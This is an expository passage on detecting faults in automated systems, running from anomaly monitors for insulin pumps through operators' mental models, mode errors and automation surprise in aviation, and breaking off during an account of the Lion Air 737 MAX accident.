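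The six healthy runs, scored in the same way as those faults, range from 0.036 to 0.086. Five of them would exceed the alarm limit of 0.0376 and set off a false alarm. The lowest fault score, 0.27, is about three times the highest healthy score, so the method does separate faulty from healthy runs in this simulator, but the alarm limit has no valid 95 percent guarantee.

The gap between the scores of healthy runs and blockages would be narrower with real patients. All the healthy runs use the same fixed settings for the patient's body, and some of the inputs are strange, such as 32 units of insulin with 27 g of carbohydrate, when someone who takes one unit per 10 g would need 2.7. Including illness, exercise and ordinary daily changes in insulin sensitivity in the calibration runs would widen the range of normal scores, and some blockages might fall inside it. If the calibration left them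 out, ordinary illness would set off the alarm. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) warns generally that conformal guarantees typically break down when new data differ from the calibration data.

A valid 95 percent guarantee would still allow frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks ten periods a day with a 5 percent false alarm rate would average one false alarm every two days. The guarantee also covers only healthy runs, so it doesn't indicate how many faults the monitor will find. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) examines the same difficulty for monitors of neural networks, including whether tuning a threshold on generic threats makes it more robust to unforeseen ones.

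### Unknown unknowns with unchanged signals

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) presents a later method from the same group, with a narrower definition of unknown unknowns. The definition starts with situations absent from development and testing, as the lattice does, but adds that they change the system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of its signals. Suppose a day's glucose and insulin values cover the same range in the same proportions as usual, but glucose now falls three hours after each dose instead of one. A histogram of each signal would look normal, even though the relation between the two has changed.

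According to a third-party summary, six of the eight benchmarks in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (2026) are simulated. Two simulate drones, two an F-8 aircraft, and two insulin delivery, with phantom meals in one and the cartridge fault in the other. The two real benchmarks cover blocked tubes in Medtronic insulin pumps and epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity.

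The new method, SPIE-AD, also refits a model and checks whether its coefficients have changed, but it doesn't need the equations in advance. It starts from a list of possible terms, keeps the few that explain the data, and refines their coefficients with a neural network. With three quantities and products of at most two of them, each equation has ten possible terms.

According to the summary, the score is the average *inner product* of the new coefficients with those from normal periods, calculated by multiplying matching coefficients and adding the results. This score can miss some changes completely. If the normal coefficients are 1 and 1, new coefficients of 2 and 0 give the same score as unchanged ones, although one influence has doubled and the other has vanished.

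Banerjee and Gupta also criticise the use of *point adjustment* in testing rival detectors, which gives a detector credit for every reading in a fault if it flags at least one. A two-hour blockage with a glucose reading every five minutes contains 24 readings. A detector that flags only the last one has found about 4 percent of them, but point adjustment raises this to 100 percent, even though the alarm came two hours late. A detector that flags 5 percent of readings at random would flag at least one of the 24, and so get full credit, about 71 percent of the time.

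They also object to choosing the alarm threshold using the test data and its labels. They report that with both advantages, even methods with no training match or beat leading detectors. *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (2026) criticizes a widely used benchmark for scoring individual points instead of whole events and for setting no rules for delay or calibration.

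The summary gives scores without point adjustment for six of the eight benchmarks. F1 is the same measure as in the meal-detection study, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD, F1 | Best rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA), simulated | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone (UAVSimG), simulated | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F-8 aircraft (F8Stuck), simulated | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin cartridge fault, simulated | 91.5 | 13.8 |
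| Blocked Medtronic tubes, real | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real | 69.0 | 33.1 |

These figures are secondhand, but a drop from simulated to real data is to be expected, since sensors are noisy and bodies change from day to day. A score of 70 could mean that three in ten alarms are false and three in ten blockages are missed. How good that is depends on how common blockages are in the test data. If blockages made up half the data, a detector that sounded the alarm constantly would score 67.

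The same conventional detector scored 13.8 on the simulated cartridge fault and 57.9 on blockages in the real pumps. One possible explanation is that real blockages shift the readings, which is what conventional detectors look for. Such blockages would then fall outside the paper's definition of an unknown unknown. Another is that blockages make up a larger share of the real test data than the cartridge fault does of the simulated data.

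The evidence that the signals stay unchanged is a statistical test that found no significant difference between normal readings and those with an unknown unknown, which does not prove that there is no difference. The summary's further claim that purely data-based methods cannot detect such faults is too strong. SPIE-AD computes its coefficients from the same readings, so they must contain the information needed to detect the faults. That information is in the order and combination of the values, which a histogram of each signal does not show.

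Other researchers use "unknown unknowns" differently. Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, use it for data points outside the known distribution, which is almost the opposite. A research abstract published by the Future of Life Institute uses it for the many aspects of the world that an AI system does not model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), groups novelties, outliers and anomalies together because all matter for safety, and does not use unknown unknowns as a separate category. One of its examples is a program that assumes temperatures are in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If nobody had foreseen that mistake, it would be an unknown unknown in the broad sense, but it would not meet the narrow definition because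 it shifts the data.

Some cases in insulin delivery are harder to classify under the narrow definition. In the summary's formal version, an unknown unknown must leave the distribution of readings unchanged, and a conventional anomaly must leave the dynamics unchanged. A patient who takes a steroid for the first time may have much higher glucose than usual and respond less to insulin. Both the readings and the dynamics then change, so this case fits neither category. The same is true of a blocked tube that sends glucose to 350 mg/dL. Exercise can change a patient's response to insulin without unusual readings, so a routine evening run would count as an unknown unknown if the definition did not also require that nobody anticipated the change.

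The narrow definition is useful for identifying faults that checks of individual signals will miss, but it leaves out too much to define the unforeseen.

### What an alarm can tell the operator

At best, a coefficient-based monitor detects that glucose no longer responds to the recorded insulin and food as it used to. It may do so before any reading is dangerous, but it needs enough data from after the change to refit the model. If collecting that data takes longer than the patient waits before taking a correction dose, the alarm comes too late to prevent the dose.

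The available signals usually don't identify the cause of an anomaly. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) found that users of a whole class of detectors did not know where an anomaly came from or how to handle it. The wording of an alert therefore matters a great deal to an insulin user. "Glucose is responding less than expected to the recorded insulin" fairly describes what the monitor has measured. "Your insulin sensitivity has fallen" names only one of several possible causes, and could lead the patient to take more insulin when the tube may be blocked.

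Because the patient is part of the plant, they also have information the monitor lacks, such as whether they ate a snack or feel ill. A patient who has eaten nothing unrecorded can rule out a snack, then replace the tube at little risk to distinguish between the two remaining possible causes. If the next doses work normally, the tube was probably at fault. An engineer reading the same log a week later could not run that test.

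## What the operator's mental model allows the operator to detect

A patient who rules out a snack and then replaces the pump's tube must already know that tubes can block and that the log can't show a blockage. That knowledge is part of the patient's mental model, which limits what they can infer from the signals.

### From expectation to detection

People are surprised when they expect one event and another occurs. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, start from this point. Pilots build a mental model of their automation from training and experience, combine it with selected information about the aircraft's present condition, and so form an expectation of what the aircraft will do next. Applied to faults, this reasoning gives an argument with three premises:

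1. An operator recognises a fault only if what they see differs from what they expected.
2. Expectations come from the operator's mental model.
3. If the model predicts the same display with the fault as without it, the operator sees no difference.

Operators notice a fault when the display differs from what their mental model predicts. This difference corresponds to the residual in the optimal control model of the pilot. To recognise the fault, operators must also have a model in which that fault would change the display. They therefore cannot recognise a fault that, according to their own model, makes no difference to the display.

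Premise 3 needs a correction. The patient who thinks that "delivered" means "absorbed" expects normal glucose whether or not the tube is kinked. When a kink raises glucose to 280 mg/dL, the patient sees the reading and the residual is large, but nothing in their mental model connects it to the tube, so they blame dinner. The residual disappears only if the display stays the same or the prediction is too vague. For example, a patient who expects anything between 80 and 250 mg/dL after a pizza will see nothing odd in 240.

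One objection to premise 1 is that people notice oddities they cannot explain, and Trippe and Mauro's evidence supports it. They searched reports that airline crews filed in 2012 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports, and found 234 in which the automation surprised the pilots. Pilots were the first to detect the problem in 78 percent of cases, and some of them never understood what had happened.

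These pilots still had simple expectations about the aircraft, such as that it would stay on course or level off at the assigned altitude. Premise 1 holds if such expectations count. But they tend to reveal problems late. In 64 percent of the reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, and air traffic control spotted 63 percent of the course deviations before the pilots did. The 78 percent figure probably also overstates how well pilots detect surprises, because surprises that nobody notices go unreported.

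Premise 2 depends on how much the term "mental model" includes. A patient may know that their glucose usually settles by bedtime without knowing why. With an alarm, the operator may not even need an expectation, because a designer has already chosen which readings count as abnormal. The premise is therefore true only if a mental model can consist of simple regularities. An operator with a good model can still form a poor expectation if they have incorrect information about the present or don't recall the relevant part of the model. A detailed model can help the operator detect problems earlier and better understand their cause.

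### Modes and mode awareness

A *mode* is a setting of the automation that determines how it responds to the same input. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe someone who gets a phone call while watching a film on a video recorder and presses "mute" on a universal remote control. Nothing happens, because the remote is in its video mode and only the television mode has a mute command. Nothing on the remote shows the current mode, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last. Pressing "mute" here is a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the device is in another.

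*Mode awareness* means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user acted. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) points out that an airliner's automation also changes mode without a command, for example when it reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's settings would make the aircraft unsafe. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without pressing a wrong button.

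The mode also determines what counts as a fault. Suppose an insulin pump has an exercise setting that aims for a higher glucose level. A steady 150 mg/dL is normal with the setting on and slightly suspicious with it off. A patient who has forgotten that the setting is on may suspect a fault that doesn't exist, and one who wrongly thinks it is on may overlook a real fault.

### A cruise control, state by state

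Andre and Degani analyse a mode error that Degani made in his own car. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 mph. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the accelerator on an exit ramp, expecting the car to slow down for a curve into a busy intersection. When the car's speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control started driving it again, and he lost control of the car.

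Pressing the brake in this car suspends the cruise control, but pressing the accelerator only overrides it temporarily. Imagine a driver who thinks that both pedals suspend it:

| Event | What the cruise control does | What the driver believes | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 40 mph | Holds 40 | It holds 40 | On |
| Driver accelerates to 60 | Waits, still engaged | It is suspended | On |
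| Driver releases the accelerator | Waits, still engaged | It is suspended | On |
| Speed falls to 40 | Holds 40 | It is suspended, and the car will keep slowing | On |

The driver's belief stops matching the car in the second row, but the driver sees no residual until the fourth. For ten miles, the wrong belief predicts exactly what the car does. The prediction first fails when the driver most needs the car to slow down.

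Degani's own mistake, by contrast, was forgetting the setting, and he may have understood the system perfectly well. Andre and Degani argue that even a complete and accurate model would not have been enough. The controls look the same whether the cruise control is only switched on or is engaged and waiting, so a driver who doesn't remember the last change can't tell whether the car will slow down or hold its speed. They deliberately don't count memory as a source of information for the driver, because they think a display should make it unnecessary.

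Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for finding such problems before anyone drives the car. It uses a machine model, which lists every state and what causes each change, and a user model, which lists the states, changes and causes as the operator understands them. It also uses a description of what the interface lets the operator see and do. The analyst feeds the same events to both models and records which machine state occurs with which belief. In an *error state*, the machine is in one mode and the user model is in another, as in the second row of the table. The method also finds changes that the operator can trigger but the user model lacks, and unavailable changes that the user model includes. The user model can be much smaller than the machine model, as long as it separates the modes the operator must tell apart to do the task.

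### Searching every state

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) uses a computer to make this kind of comparison. In *model checking*, a program examines every state that a described system can reach. Rushby applies it to an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions.

One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet. This armed the altitude setting, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen altitude. At about 4,100 feet, the autopilot switched to capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed the altitude setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, and because the altitude setting was disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. Passing that altitude, the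 captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain noticed the problem because he expected the aircraft to stop at 5,000 feet, but his explanation was wrong. The altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign of the danger was that the letters "ALT" had vanished from a small display window. At the new rate of climb, the window was blank for at least 13 seconds before the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

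Rushby assumes a pilot with a simple and reasonable mental model. In this model, the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture setting determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the setting stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The model has no separate capture mode.

| Event | Climb mode | Setting armed? | Pilot expects a level-off? | Will the aircraft level off? |
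|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

Rushby required the pilot's expectation to be "yes" exactly when the setting is armed or the autopilot is in capture mode. The program tried the possible events in different orders and found this sequence in 0.24 seconds.

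Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by hand and proposed keeping the setting armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added this repair, the program found that pressing "altitude hold" on the way up now disarmed the setting, though the modelled pilot believed it was still armed. After he changed that, the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the arming button again during the final levelling-off, the modelled pilot thought the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft kept levelling off. In Rushby's final version, the button does nothing during capture, and the program found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states.

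Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at any moment, and added a light that is on when the setting is armed. If the pilot looks at the light before every action, the belief is right after every action. It can still be wrong between actions, but Rushby considers this unimportant because it never causes a surprise when the pilot acts. A wrong belief between actions matters more for someone who mostly watches, such as a pump user, who may go for hours without doing anything that would prompt a look at such a light.

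Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. A model checker tries all of them, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Rushby reports that in hardware and protocol design, completely checking a simplified model generally finds more problems than partially testing the real system. He recommends using both methods. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation of the pilot and the automation.

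### What an operator can know

Model checking finds mismatches one at a time. A logical proof can sometimes show that no mental model would let the operator detect a particular problem. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses two definitions of knowledge for such proofs. In the ideal sense, written K, an operator knows a fact if it is true in every situation that would look the same to them. In the bounded sense, written K̂, the operator knows only what they would conclude from the display, from automatic judgments such as which of two numbers is larger, and from a single round of inferences in their mental model.

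A mental model is *sound* if everything the operator concludes with it is true. It is *adequate* if it is also sufficient for recognising every unacceptable state:

p_bad ⇒ K̂ p_bad

Here p_bad means that the system's present behaviour is unacceptable. An operator who always suspects a fault would never miss one but would often be wrong, so soundness excludes such an operator. Moses and Shamo prove that with a sound model, K̂φ implies Kφ for any fact φ. If a bad state looks the same to the operator as a good one, K p_bad is false there, so an operator with a sound model cannot detect it.

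Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The machine used the old values while the screen showed the new ones. They compare two runs in which the operator does the same things and sees the same screen, but the machine processes the correction in only one. The operator cannot know which run they are in, however well trained they are. If the machine shows that it isn't ready until it has processed the correction, a sound model can be adequate.

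The two definitions separate problems that need different remedies. If K fails, the operator needs another signal. If K holds but K̂ fails, the information is available but the operator's model lacks the inference needed to use it. For example, the patient who equates "delivered" with "absorbed" doesn't infer that the tube may be at fault.

The logic is stricter than real supervision needs to be because it does not account for reasonable suspicion, which is enough to justify replacing a tube. The definitions also assume that the operator perceives the display correctly and immediately draws every available inference.

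### When the real operator has a different model

All these methods check a written version of the operator's mental model. Rushby acknowledges that nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly and proposes taking plausible ones from training materials or human factors experts. A surprise found this way is worth fixing, because at least some pilots probably share the written model. Finding no surprises is much weaker evidence that pilots won't be surprised, because their own models may differ from the written one.

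In Rushby's final version, the rule that makes the arming button do nothing during capture applies to the pilot's belief as well as to the autopilot. The modelled pilot therefore knows that the button does nothing in capture mode, although the original mental model had no capture mode. A pilot with the original model who presses the button during capture will wrongly think the capture is cancelled. The program reports no error because its input doesn't include such a pilot. If the aircraft has the light, a pilot who looks at it again after pressing the button will see that the setting is still armed.

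Some mismatches fall outside the comparison. Rushby lists difficulty in recalling the right mental model and excessive demands on attention. His description also covers only the changes between modes, and he says he doesn't know whether it matches the real autopilot. The same limits apply to formal verification in general. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that a proof concerns "an appropriately scaled model of a system". In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) describe the person's goals and behaviour separately from the interface, the automation and the environment. An analyst can therefore substitute a different description of the operator and run the check again, but someone still has to think of that description.

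### What airline pilots knew

Sarter and Woods tested what 20 airline pilots knew about the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly a programmed route and manage speed and altitude. Fourteen had averaged about 1,000 hours flying with such automation, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilot what the system was doing and what it would do next.

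Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any given routine task, such as changing the route, but more than 14 showed gaps on each of seven harder tasks. One of the harder tasks was to describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it was necessary.

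| Question or task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| State the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Leave approach mode once it is tracking the runway | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Engage approach mode for the descent | 8 forgot to set a lower altitude first |

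The last row differs from the others because the simulator showed the pilots that they were wrong. They engaged the mode, expected a descent and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Pilots rarely have to abandon a takeoff, so they don't discover wrong beliefs about it this way in ordinary flying. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods call this unawareness of gaps in one's own knowledge *miscalibration*. They suggest that pilots stick to a few familiar methods, so they seldom encounter the parts of the automation they misunderstand, and that when they do, the displays give them too little feedback to learn from. They also describe *inert knowledge*, facts that a pilot can recite but doesn't apply. Three pilots knew how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff but couldn't use that knowledge to abort a takeoff.

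Experience made a large difference on only three of the prepared tasks, none of which was among the seven hardest. However, five of the six trained but inexperienced pilots entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would use it at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

To test detection directly, the observer switched off the signal for the *glideslope*, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, during the final descent. Its indicator and the guidance bars then vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The failure came at about 3,000 feet, a height an airliner descending at a typical 700 feet per minute loses in little more than four minutes. The researchers didn't time the delays, however, so we don't know how many pilots were slow. One of their figures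 for who understood the consequences, 54 percent, is impossible with 20 pilots but would fit 7 out of 13.

Gaps were common in this small group of volunteers, but Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose them, so the results don't show how often the gaps cause trouble. Most of the questions also tested whether pilots could predict or explain the automation's behavior, which is easier to measure than whether they would notice a fault unprompted.

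### Explanations and conceptions

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked a larger group to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected. They received usable questionnaires from 178 airline pilots, each of whom was given three of five scenarios.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
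|---|---|
| Flew through the beam that marks the runway's centreline | 83.1% |
| Climbed straight ahead after takeoff despite a command to turn | 48.3% |
| Kept climbing after a change of altitude during capture | 49.4% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29.2% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | 21.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19 to 86 percent, but those figures are numbers of pilots, not percentages. In the easiest case, the mistake is turning too late, which a pilot flying by hand could also do. The hardest two depend on how the flight computer stores and uses data that the pilot can't see. About half the pilots could explain the altitude scenario, which closely resembles the event Rushby analysed.

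Rank, years of flying, flight hours and the source of a pilot's automation training were not significantly related to performance. Pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable did better overall. In the programmed descent, each extra point on the predictability scale was associated with about three times the odds of giving only acceptable explanations. Pilots who rated the system as more complex also did better on that scenario, which may mean that the pilots who understood the system best were more aware of its complexity.

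The ratings may result from good mental models rather than produce them, because understanding a system makes it easier to predict. Few of the many relationships tested were significant, and some of those could be due to chance. Pilots learned from the questionnaire that something unexpected had happened, so it measured whether they could explain a surprise. A pilot who couldn't explain the missed altitude limits might still have noticed them.

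### How complete a model must be

Nobody can keep every state of a flight computer in mind. Mauro and colleagues say that pilots need to know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches a target or fails to. They say pilots don't need to know the engineering. An insulin pump user could learn the pump's automatic mode in the same way. The mode controls the rate of insulin delivery and aims for a set glucose level, using sensor readings and a record of the insulin delivered.

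Operators have good reason to keep their mental models simple. Under time pressure, an operator can make only a few inferences, as Moses and Shamo assume when they allow a single round of reasoning. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's study mostly chose the simpler controls when they were busy at low altitude, which let them avoid looking at the keyboard. A simple model is also easier to remember. Rushby suggests measuring a design's complexity by the smallest mental model that can keep track of it, and treating the design as too complex if even that model is large.

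The argument against simplified mental models is that people tend to leave out the wrong parts. Rushby cites Denis Javaux and Peter Polson's suggestion that operators unconsciously drop the parts of a model they rarely use. These parts cover events such as abandoned takeoffs and failed guidance signals, where a wrong expectation is most dangerous and the operator has had the fewest chances to find out that it is wrong. Mauro and colleagues similarly object that teaching pilots only set procedures makes the automation seem simpler but leaves them without an explanation when a situation falls outside those procedures.

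Both sides can be right, because a model can leave things out for two different reasons. An operator can safely merge states that never require different actions, but leaving out a state because it seldom occurs may be unsafe. The pilot's model, which had no capture mode, failed with the original autopilot because selecting a new climb rate had a different result in that mode. The repair removed that difference, so the pilot's unchanged model became good enough on that point.

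The same test works for an insulin pump. Patients don't need to know how the control program forecasts glucose, because knowing would rarely change what they do. They need to know the difference between "delivered" and "absorbed" insulin, even if months go by before it matters.

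## Automation surprise

An operator whose mental model leaves out something important often discovers the gap only when the machine does something unexpected. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) take their definition of *automation surprise* from earlier work with Charles Billings: a situation in which a crew is surprised by something the automation does or fails to do. For example, an airliner may fly past the point where the crew expected it to start descending.

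In this account, an automation surprise begins well before anyone is surprised, when what the crew thinks the automation will do no longer matches what it is set up to do. Rather than noticing the mismatch on the displays that show the automation's state, the crew generally discovers it when the aircraft behaves strangely, and by then there may be little time left to recover.

### Mode errors, failures and startle

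A mode error is something the operator does. Suppose a pilot dials in 3.3 for a 3.3-degree descent, but the autopilot is in a mode where 3.3 means 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, the aircraft descends about four times as fast as the pilot intended. The pilot makes the error when turning the dial but is surprised only on noticing the steep descent, which may never happen.

An equipment failure is a fault in a part, and it need not cause automation surprise. If a screen goes dark and the crew uses the spare, the automation is still doing what they expect. Surprise can also occur without a failure, as it did for the captain in the previous section whose aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet while his autopilot was working as its designers intended. Some events involve both a failure and a surprise. Trippe and Mauro could trace the source of ten unexpected autopilot disconnections,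 and eight of them apparently began with a problem in the automation or another aircraft system.

*Startle* is a fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as lightning striking the aircraft's nose. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Aviation Safety Agency, treats startle and surprise as effects that can each harm a pilot's performance. They can occur together or separately. A slow drift off course can surprise a pilot without startling them, while a pilot who expects thunder may still be startled by it.

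### How the gap opens

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the operator's mental model has gaps.

When a system acts without an immediate instruction, the operator may still have helped cause the action. Trippe and Mauro found that pilots' own actions led to 140 of the 213 surprises whose source they could identify. In 73 of those 140 cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. A pilot who reprograms the route after such an instruction might make a slip that has no effect until the next turn, and by then may no longer connect the two. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews reprogram a lot and have little time to check.

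Feedback can be weak even when the information is on the screen. Airliners show the current mode as a few letters on the main flight display, and one pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." A control engineer would call the mode observable, since anyone who reads the letters can work it out. Woods and Sarter use "observability" to mean the mental work of getting meaning from the data. They think a display supports this work well if it helps people notice things they weren't looking for.

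An insulin pump can meet all three conditions. It changes its delivery every few minutes without instruction from the patient, its log records how much insulin it delivered but not how much the body absorbed, and the patient may not know that the two amounts can differ.

Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* divides the causes of surprise into inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state. For example, one patient may not know that an insulin pump's exercise setting raises the glucose target, while another knows this but doesn't realise that the setting is on. Teaching the second patient how the setting works would not prevent the surprise.

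The category of inadequate information covers several problems. Trippe and Mauro point out that pilots may look at the wrong data, misread the right data, or correctly read data that is wrong. A better display might help pilots who misread data, but clearly displaying a false sensor reading can make things worse.

### How often pilots report surprises

In the 1990s, researchers collected examples of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation was unusually independent for its time. These examples show what kinds of surprise occur. To estimate how common they are, researchers have to ask everyone in a defined group of pilots the same question, and the surveys that did this asked quite different questions from one another.

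The *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) describes a survey of airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region by the Australian government's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation. The Bureau sent out 5,023 forms and got 1,268 back. Of the respondents, 61 percent agreed that some things about automation still took them by surprise, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were surprised. Airbus pilots were more likely to agree than Boeing pilots, but the Boeing pilots had on average about 600 more hours on their aircraft, which may explain part of the difference.

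The Bureau also defined automation surprise as a weakness in the pilot's mental model, which makes one possible cause part of the definition. Under that definition, a pilot who had an excellent mental model but relied on a faulty sensor would not have had an automation surprise.

*Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. The pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per 110 flights. Fewer than one in ten surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

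Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an aviation news article, reports a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots averaged two mode confusions a year. *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, published in 2025, reports a survey with a broader question, in which nearly all pilots had experienced a startling or surprising event that affected them. Those events included disorientation and tail rotor incidents, so many probably had nothing to do with automation.

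| Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,268 airline pilots, Asia-Pacific | Agreement that automation still surprises them | 61% |
| 200 Dutch airline pilots | Automation surprises per pilot | About 3 a year |
| 145 airline pilots | Mode confusions per pilot | 2 a year |
| 234 helicopter pilots | Any impactful startle or surprise | 96% |

The Dutch estimate is the most useful of these because it counts automation surprises over time. The figure for mode confusion is similar, but it is secondhand and covers a narrower problem.

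Surprises look much more serious in accident records. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), analysed safety and operational data. According to Avi-Go, its report found automation-related surprise in 23 percent of the accidents and 45 percent of the incidents reviewed. These figures are compatible with the Dutch ones. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel in which coordination problems are easy to see in simulators, occur occasionally in ordinary flying, usually without consequences, and contribute to a few accidents. They credit pilots' skill and workarounds for much of the narrowing.

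### Surprise as a late form of detection

Operators are surprised only when they detect something, so surveys of surprises count only the gaps that pilots discovered. A low count can mean either that there were few gaps or that pilots missed most of them.

Pilots can report only the misunderstandings they notice. Suppose a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing six times a year, notices three times, and reports three surprises. If training helps the pilot notice five of the six misunderstandings, the reported rate rises by two-thirds, although the automation is no more confusing and the pilot is probably safer. Pilots also forget surprises, and some may not want to admit to them.

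The wording of a survey question can exaggerate how often pilots detect automation surprises themselves. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that 89 percent of respondents to the same Dutch survey discovered their latest surprise themselves. Alerting systems accounted for 7 percent, fellow pilots 5 percent and air traffic controllers none. But the survey asked about the last time the pilot exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who says that has usually already noticed something. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, by contrast, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same moment in 20 percent of cases. Incident reports have the opposite bias, since a pilot has more reason to file one after a controller has seen the deviation.

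Avi-Go describes a Thai Airways Boeing 777 that descended too low while approaching Melbourne in July 2011. Controllers noticed and told the crew to abandon the approach, but the crew took about a minute to start climbing. Australian investigators concluded that a change in pitch by the autopilot had probably surprised the captain.

Woods and Sarter note that some accidents happened because crews did not discover their misunderstanding of the automation until it was too late. They suggest that "managed flight into terrain" describes some of these crashes better than the usual "controlled flight into terrain", because the automation was flying the aircraft while the crew supervised.

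A pump user can miss a surprise in more ways than a pilot can. The user may sleep through hours of rising glucose, blame each high reading on the last meal, or be too confused by low glucose to notice that anything is wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading led the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

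*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the Lion Air flight from the Indonesian investigators' report. The false reading came from the left sensor for *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift.

| Stage of the flight | What the crew could see or feel | What caused it |
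|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | The captain's control column shook, warning of a stall | The false sensor reading |
| Seconds later | Alerts that the two sides disagreed on airspeed, altitude and control pressure | Left and right computers using different data |
| Flaps retracted | The column began to push forward | Retracting the flaps had armed MCAS |
| Flaps extended again | The pushing stopped | MCAS was no longer armed |
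| Flaps retracted again | The pushing returned many times | 21 MCAS activations |
| Captain handed over control | The aircraft was level in trim and flying | MCAS was still armed |

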